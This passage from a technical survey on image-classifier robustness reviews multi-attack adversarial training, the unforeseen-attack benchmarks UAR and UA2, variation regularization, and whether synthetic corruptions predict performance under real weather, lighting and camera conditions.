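The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ noise of 4/255 and the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. The network trained only on noise scored 71.0% on noise but about 9% on rotations and shifts. The network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% on noise. The maximum strategy reached 65.7% under the union, about five points below the best possible 71.0%. The attacks may have conflicted less because the noise was half as large as in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues and there were no warps.

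Combining the two attacks at reduced strength still lowered that network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. For example, the adversary could use half of each budget by rotating up to 15°, shifting up to 1.5 pixels and adding noise of 2/255. High union accuracy therefore does not guarantee robustness to blends of the same attacks, as the chained attacks of Hsiung and colleagues also suggest.

Training on several attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on handwritten digits with L∞, L1 and L2 noise. The networks seemed to resist gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but attacks that use no gradients lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Most pixels in these images are exactly zero, and the networks had learned to ignore values below a threshold. The gradient at a zero pixel was therefore zero, even though raising the pixel past the threshold could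 change the network's prediction.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train on several Lp balls, notes that random restarts of the attacks might lower some of Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies. But Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so this may not apply to the figures above.

### Scoring networks on six unseen attacks

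A result on one or two held-out attacks may depend on which ones the researcher happened to choose. Kang and colleagues therefore trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, using eight attacks: L∞, L2 and L1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, fog, snow, and Gabor, which overlays small striped patches. They first recorded ATA(A, ε), the best accuracy that training on attack A achieved against that attack at size ε. A network's score on A then compares its accuracy with this standard at six sizes:

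UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

An Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as networks trained on it. For fog, the best accuracies average 74.9%, so a network that averages 37.5% scores 50. The mean score (mUAR) covers the six attacks other than L∞ and L2 noise, so all six are new to a network trained on either of those.

The L2 radii in the table assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

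| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR on L∞ noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Training on noise more than triples mUAR, the score on attacks not used in training. But as the L∞ training radius grows from 4/255 to 32/255, the score on L∞ noise rises by 16 points while mUAR falls by more than 10. A developer who tested only on L∞ noise would therefore choose one of the networks that does worse on unseen attacks.

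L2 training does better than L∞ training. The L2 network with radius 4.7 has higher clean accuracy and mUAR than the L∞ network with radius 8/255. L2 training substantially improves the score on every held-out attack except fog, the same weakness that appeared on the fog images of CIFAR-10-C.

Adding a second attack to training again helped little. Joint training on L∞ and L2 noise took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L∞ noise with Elastic made results worse. One jointly trained network scored 43 on Elastic, while a network trained on Elastic alone at the same size scored 91.

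Kang and colleagues also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet without adversarial examples. These networks are not strictly comparable with those in the table. AugMix, which trains on randomly edited images, raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy. It also raised the fog score from 15.8 to 28.6, while L2 training did not improve that score.

### When low loss on one set limits loss on another

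Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when training on a set S protects against a larger set T that contains it. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g that acts on the features. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ],

which is the largest distance between the features of two altered versions of an image, averaged over images. Their bound is

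L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ V(h, T).

L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, σ limits how fast g's output changes with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with that output.

Both sets contain the original image. The features of the worst image in T can differ from the original's by at most the largest distance within T(x), so the loss on that image can exceed the loss on the original by at most ρσ times that distance. The loss on the original is no greater than the worst loss over S. If ρσ is 1 and the variation over T is 0.5, moving from S to T therefore raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.5.

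A developer who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s that satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the model can represent. The function s must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does, so reducing variation over S lowers the bound on V(h, T). For a linear feature extractor and two L2 balls, s can multiply its input by the ratio of the radii, because tripling the radius triples the variation.

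The assumption can fail. If S contains only the original image, the variation over S is always zero, however large it is over T. The assumption can also fail when S is the brightness segment from the first section, because a network's output can be unaffected by overall brightness and still change a lot under noise. The assumption is therefore more plausible when S is an Lp ball or a perceptual set than when it is a parametric set with few dimensions.

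Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists between Lp balls when the feature extractor is linear and not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set. All the sets they tested were Lp balls or unions of them, and they acknowledge that the bound can be quite loose.

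The theory suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training, called variation regularization:

max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.

For an Lp ball, PGD computes the second term by perturbing two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to differences in the class scores.

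| Training | Dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with penalty | Union accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| L∞ noise | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 72.9% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| L∞ noise | ImageNette | 80.6% → 78.0% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| L2 noise | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 51.5% | 0.4% → 3.1% |
| PAT, bound 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 86.6% → 85.1% | 2.1% → 24.9% |
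| PAT, bound 1.0 | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% → 72.5% | 27.8% → 28.8% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The union test used somewhat larger noise for the noise-trained networks than for the PAT networks, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

The penalty raised union accuracy in every row. It barely changed the noise-trained networks' accuracy on their own training attack, but it made the PAT networks much more robust to perceptual attacks. At the smaller bound, the PAT network's accuracy under LPA rose from 2.2% to 29.7%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from warps, where the L2-trained network improved from 0.8% to 34.4%. The result for PAT at the smaller bound is the most useful in practice, because it recovers most of the union accuracy of the larger bound with clean accuracy about 13 points higher. However, its accuracy under L∞ noise fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

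Dai and colleagues also question whether PAT's test attacks were unforeseen, because the perceptual set already contains a large portion of them. On that view, PAT succeeds partly because its training set covers many of the attacks it was tested on.

### A broader set of attacks

The 2023 version of the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues keeps the name ImageNet-UA but changes the attacks and the score. Its Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is the plain average accuracy under eight attacks, each at one medium size:

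UA2 = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A).

Four of the attacks are versions of JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor. The others are Kaleidoscope, Wood (rings like wood grain), Glitch (shifted color bars) and Pixel (uneven pixelation). UA2 does not divide by the accuracy of specialist networks, so it cannot be compared with mUAR.

| Network | Clean accuracy | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
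| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2 radius 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

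Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage over L∞ training comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L∞ network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. The choice of test attacks can therefore determine which kind of training appears to generalize better.

DINOv2 has the highest score without any adversarial training, although its accuracy under a stronger L∞ attack fell to zero, as described earlier. It is far better than the adversarially trained ViT-base on Kaleidoscope and Elastic, but far worse on JPEG and snow. Neither large-scale pretraining nor noise training protects against all the families.

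On a 100-class version of the benchmark, PAT scored 26.2% without variation regularization and 29.5% with it. The paper's text gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained network, but its detailed results list an L2-trained network at 25.0%, so the lead of PAT without regularization is either 3.6 or 1.2 points. Clean accuracy was 75.0% without regularization and 69.4% with it.

On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues found that PixMix, a data augmentation method, raised the UA2 of an L∞-trained network from 37.3% to 45.1% and its clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. The Meta Noise Generator, which learns training perturbations for several Lp balls at once, reached a UA2 of 51.1%. The paper's text compares this with 21.4% for an L2-trained network, but an L∞-trained network had scored 39.8%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 11 points.

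Plain L∞ training did just as well when it had enough data, so adding images can apparently help as much as training against more kinds of attack. With a training set a thousand times larger, generated by a diffusion model, L∞ training reached a UA2 of 51.5% and a clean accuracy of 92.4%.

### Common corruptions and optimized attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared UA2 with performance on ImageNet-C. For each ResNet-50 below, they measured accuracy on the eight attacks before and after optimization. ImageNet-C error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

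| Training | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, unoptimized attacks | Accuracy, optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 noise | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ noise | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Networks with low ImageNet-C error also do well on the unoptimized attacks. The two adversarially trained networks do worst on both measures, but they do best when the attacks are optimized. The same programs produce the optimized and unoptimized versions of each attack, so this reversal comes from the optimization and not from the kind of image change.

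Real fog and blur are not tuned to a network, so a high UA2 score could mislead someone choosing a classifier for bad weather. Adversarial training used large radii for both networks, which lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points. The much smaller radii that Kireev and colleagues found best for corruptions might avoid some of this conflict.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many developers now start from a pretrained network and fine-tune it on a small dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how well robustness carries over in this setting. It covers 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six datasets. All adversarial training used L∞ noise of 4/255. The tests used clean images, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and 11 common corruptions.

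The study computed a rank correlation for each pair of these five conditions. The correlation is high when the networks that do well under one condition also do well under the other. With full fine-tuning, it averaged 0.795 overall, 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones, so results on one kind of change predict results on others less well for small networks.

These correlations may overstate transfer. They measure how similarly the networks rank across conditions, so they could be high even if every network lost most of its accuracy on an unseen attack. Clean accuracy is one of the five conditions, and a generally better network will tend to lead on several of them. The tests also left out adversarial warps and recolorings, the families on which noise training differed most in the earlier experiments.

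The accuracies are more encouraging. ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, had the highest average accuracy, 66% across all datasets and conditions. On two of the six datasets, the best network exceeded 80% under every condition. Pretraining on a large labeled collection worked best when fine-tuning was long, while adversarial pretraining worked best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer.

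Fine-tuning on one corruption without a worst-case search can improve accuracy on that corruption while barely affecting accuracy on another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* found that training on Gaussian blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, with heavier training blur helping more. Accuracy on noisy images hardly changed.

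To look for a cause inside the network, the same study compared clean images with their blurred copies using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features. Their features were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. But the fine-tuned network reached the correct class at an earlier layer, so it may have learned to make better use of features it already had for blurred images. That would help explain why the gain did not extend to noise, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

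## Whether a parametric set can cover natural variation

Weather, light and cameras vary in more ways than any list of formulas contains, and a geometric argument suggests that no such list can be complete. A developer who responds to narrow robustness by adding noise, then fog, then glare to the training set would therefore still miss some natural variation.

### Counting dimensions

Let A(x, δ) be a smooth transformation of an image x with k parameters δ. A small change Δδ in the parameters changes the image by about J Δδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives with respect to δ. For a CIFAR-10 image, J has 3,072 rows and only k columns, so the set of transformed images extends in at most k independent directions at each point. If k is less than 3,072, the set has zero volume in pixel space and excludes almost every possible image.

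Adding more perturbation families barely improves coverage. The union of fifty families with ten parameters each still has at most ten dimensions, and applying all fifty in sequence gives at most 500. Even a 500-dimensional set captures, on average, only about a sixth of the squared length of a small random pixel change.

A perturbation set built from one family of transformations can miss images produced by another. For example, the four-pixel row (0, 1, 0, 0) is a white dot on black. A blur that replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's turns it into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). Brightness and contrast changes can only produce rows of the form a(0, 1, 0, 0) + b. The closest of these has a = 1/3 and b = 1/6, which gives about (0.17, 0.5, 0.17, 0.17), at an L2 distance of 0.20 from the blurred row. No setting can match the blurred row exactly, because brightness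 and contrast changes keep the three black pixels equal and blur makes them unequal.

Counting dimensions proves less than it seems to, because most points in pixel space look like static that no camera produces. Natural conditions may fill only a thin surface in that space, and a parametric set would then only have to come close to that surface. Counting dimensions also doesn't rule out a set with one parameter per pixel, such as an Lp ball, which has enough dimensions but doesn't extend far enough in any of them.

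### Approximate coverage

A classifier can handle an image outside the perturbation set it was trained on if the image is close to that set. If the classifier's loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, its loss on the blurred row can exceed its worst loss over the brightness-and-contrast set by at most about 0.20K. For ordinary networks K is very large, since tiny pixel changes can raise the loss from near zero to several units. Training on a small L2 ball reduces this sensitivity, which may partly explain why Kireev and colleagues found that a ball of radius 0.1 helped with corruptions at least ten times farther away.

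The gap between a natural variation and its closest match in the set may also matter less in the features the classifier uses than in the pixels. In the example, a classifier that looks only for the brightest pixel gives the same answer for the blurred row and its closest match, but one that compares the third pixel with the fourth gives different answers.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured coverage in features. They describe a transformation t by its average effect on the last hidden layer h of an ordinary network:

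f(t) = E[h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where E averages over 100 images. They then draw 100,000 random transformations from a training recipe and find the one closest to the corruption:

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖₂,

where a runs over the drawn transformations and f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the corruption.

The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. The distance between the average training image and the average test image would have risen steadily as the share of noisy images fell, making it a poor predictor of the error.

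"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" compares 512 training recipes, one for every subset of nine simple image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between a recipe's distance from the corruption and the trained model's error on it was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, possibly because brightness varies so much from one image to the next. Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, so recipes that did this helped with motion blur even though none of them included it.

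If nearness explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions far from the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C in feature space. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
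|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, kept an eighth of its gain. AugMix, which mixes many kinds of edit, kept more than half, both alone and combined with DeepAugment. ANT, which learns its noise adversarially and so is the closest of these methods to worst-case training, kept about two fifths. The published ANT and DeepAugment networks used different training settings from the others, so small differences between rows mean little.

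The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one new type of noise, but by about two points on another corruption, inverse sparkles. So approximate coverage works, but a developer who doesn't know what conditions to expect can't measure how close the training perturbations are to them.

### Sets that contain other classes

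Widening the set to cover nearly all natural variation also adds perturbations that change or hide what an image shows. A rotation range that extends to 180° turns a 6 into a 9. Fog at full density turns photographs of a cat and a dog into the same gray rectangle, which then belongs to both perturbation sets. A classifier can give that rectangle only one label, so it fails the worst-case test on at least one of the two photographs.

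Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish sensitivity errors, in which a perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the true label, from invariance errors, in which it changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity errors, but it can cause invariance errors if the perturbation set is too large.

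They demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under L∞ changes of up to 0.4. An automated method altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people labeled the results. The network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels on only 63% of the images. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered some changes that turned one digit into another.

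A limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran these tests only on handwritten digits, but they argue that photographs have the same problem. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognize. A classifier that is robust within a radius of 19 must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a smaller radius excludes the harmless noise.

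A better measure of distance could ease this conflict, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With an aligned distance and one labeled example per class, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding the nearest example. The same difficulty applies to LPIPS and any future perceptual distance. A small radius could still be safe in practice, but it may exclude thick fog and other obvious but harmless changes.

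A stronger generator still needs a boundary between changes that preserve the label and changes that don't. A generator with a rich enough code can turn a photograph of a cat into any natural photograph, including one of a dog, and making its output more realistic doesn't prevent this. Unlabeled training photographs can show which changes occur, but they don't determine which changes should preserve the label. Stutz and colleagues addressed this by training a separate generator for each class. This works only to the extent that each generator has learned where its class ends, which is itself the classification problem.

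Wong and Kolter's paired photographs partly answer the question, because both pictures in a pair show the same scene. Someone still has to choose which pairs to collect and how far the latent code may move. At the full radius of Wong and Kolter's lighting set, the adversarial search produced shadows that hid the objects.

Tramèr and colleagues found that changes known to be harmless can help locate the boundary between classes. Networks trained on small rotations and shifts as well as L∞ noise agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large noise bounds still agreed less often than an undefended network.

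### Early tests on changes outside the training set

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted images from 16 everyday categories. A network trained on one distortion consistently beat people at recognizing images with that distortion. Networks trained on eight kinds of image did well on all eight. But when training left out only uniform noise or only salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

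Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on every distortion is infeasible because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. Their result was an extreme case because the noise was strong, and they added the uniform noise only after removing color and cutting contrast to 30%. The held-out corruptions in later work were often closer to those used in training, and gains on them were correspondingly larger.

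Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned to unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet networks, many of them on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that reproduces the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. More accurate networks do better on almost any test, so they subtracted the accuracy that a network's ordinary score predicts:

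ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β is a curve fitted to networks without robustness training. This "effective robustness" on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to Lp attacks.

Lp-trained networks had effective robustness to the small changes between neighboring video frames. On one video dataset, they scored on average 6.7 points above the score predicted from their ordinary accuracy. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the ResNet-50s among them averaged 8.5 points below their undefended counterparts.

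ImageNetV2 contains neither simulated fog nor deliberate blur, so a weak correlation there doesn't show that blur training fails on real blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) tested this directly with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Larger labeled dataset (ImageNet-21K) | 59% | 54.8% |
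| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| L∞ noise, 4/255 | 74% | 71.6% |

Training on artificial edits helped with real blur, but the gain was seven points, compared with 20 on synthetic blur. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. L∞ training did worst on both, largely because it had almost doubled the error on clean images.

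The same edits did little to help with a change of country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of business from North American storefronts. The error rose from 27.2% on North American storefronts to 56.7% on French ones, whose buildings and signs differ in ways that no formula for blur, color or noise can reproduce. With the four kinds of augmentation they tried, the error in France was between 55.4% and 59.3%.

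Mintun and colleagues suggest that the studies by Taori and Hendrycks seem to conflict because synthetic changes resemble some natural changes and not others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites later work in which the link between synthetic and natural robustness grew stronger as researchers included more kinds of synthetic change.

Results on adversarial training are also mixed. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an L∞-trained network had an error rate of 68.6%, against 63.9% for an ordinary network. But Taori and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network with a modified architecture gained 5.7 points on the same dataset. The best network without extra data reached 57.8% accuracy with AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images together but normalizes them separately.

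### Real weather, lamps and cameras

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated weather with photographs of real weather in driving scenes. They took networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene, and tested each one on simulated corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

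| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation of scores across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Networks' scores on simulated snow account for about 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow (a correlation of 0.867, squared), but the figure for fog is only 12%. Oddly, simulated frost predicted scores on real fog better than simulated fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

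Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but the fog result is a serious exception for anyone who trains on simulated fog. The correlations also use raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues corrected for ordinary accuracy, so part of the agreement may only mean that better networks do better on every test. A simulated condition that ranks networks correctly may still be poor training material.

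*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of real lighting and cameras by photographing printed copies of 1,000 ImageNet pictures under six lighting conditions. With the camera on automatic exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original pictures to 17.6%. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 36.2%, though its training dataset was also larger. DINOv2-g, a very large network pretrained on 142 million images, scored 62.8%.

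Baek and colleagues also improved accuracy by changing the camera settings without changing the network. Their method, Lens, takes the same picture at up to 27 settings and keeps the image on which the classifier is most confident. It raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 17.6% to 43.3%, which is higher than the augmented ResNet-50 on automatic exposure but well below DINOv2-g.

A replication in November 2026 casts doubt on how much of this concerns lighting. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 of the same pictures at two sizes and photographed them at five light levels with two camera framings. The table gives accuracy with automatic exposure.

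| Photographs | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | DINOv2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 11.7% | 26.0% | 53.3% |
| Small print, wide framing | 20.0% | 64.3% | 89.0% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0% | 61.0% | 92.7% |
| Large print, wide framing | 70.0% | 71.0% | 95.0% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3% | 71.7% | 95.0% |

The light levels were the same in the last four rows, yet ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 71.3%, so printing and framing evidently mattered a great deal. Augmentation added 44 points for small prints in the wide framing and 31 when the camera zoomed in, but one point or less for large prints. Small prints lose fine detail, much as blurred and pixelated images do, so augmentation was probably helping with the lost detail rather than with the light. Lens's average advantage over automatic exposure also disappeared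 in all four new setups.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects (a model dog, two cars and a frog) under three lights. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 50.0% of cases correctly, and the augmented ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g each classified 66.7% correctly. With only 12 combinations of object and light, the gap is about two cases.

None of these three studies tested an adversarially trained network, so even in the newest work it is still unknown whether training on worst-case simulated weather or lighting would help with the real conditions.

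### Three positions on what to train for

One response is to model only the known hazards of a single deployment. A factory camera, for example, may face only dust, vibration and a few lamps. This approach has the most direct evidence, since training on a family of perturbations nearly always helps with that family. Some of that evidence comes from real conditions. Robey and colleagues improved accuracy on photographs of bright and dark signs, and training with random color changes helped Watanabe and colleagues' robot under a physical lamp.

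The list of perturbations can also be long, because Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar images is enough, and that the benefit of a few similar edits far outweighs the harm of adding many dissimilar ones. The model may still fail on perturbations the developer omits, as Geirhos and colleagues showed with noise left out of training. A hazard on the list can also be modeled badly, which is a risk with simulated fog.

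A general perceptual set does not require a list of transformations, which makes it attractive against an attacker who can choose any small change. The main evidence in its favor is PAT's results on attacks it was not trained on. The case is weaker for natural variation, because the perceptual bound is not meant to include obvious changes such as thick fog, and PAT had a higher error on simulated weather than ordinary training did. However, nobody has yet tested the approach on real weather, and better perceptual distances than LPIPS now exist.

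Training on broad data requires no formula or distance to define a perturbation set. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small, with the best network reducing the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Size alone was not enough, since a network trained on 300 million images showed no benefit.

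More recent networks look better, but they differ in several ways at once. DINOv2-b and SwinV2-B have almost the same number of parameters, but DINOv2-b trained on far more images and by a different method. On Yuan and colleagues' small prints, photographed with wide framing, DINOv2-b scored 83.3% and SwinV2-B scored 44.0%. On large prints, with the camera zoomed in, they scored 94.7% and 95.0%. Like augmentation, broad pretraining helped most where the photographs had lost detail. DINOv2 scored zero under AutoAttack, so broad pretraining also gives no protection against an attacker.

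Hendrycks and colleagues compared artificial edits and broad data on one architecture, ResNeXt-101. The ImageNet-C column is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 42.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 44.5 | 52.1% | 11.5% |
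| Pretraining on a billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 75.8% | 45.4% |

Artificial edits did better than Instagram pretraining on simulated damage, which the edits resemble. Instagram pretraining did far better on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R and on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, perhaps partly because Instagram contains many paintings and cartoons, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labeled images as the standard set, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points.
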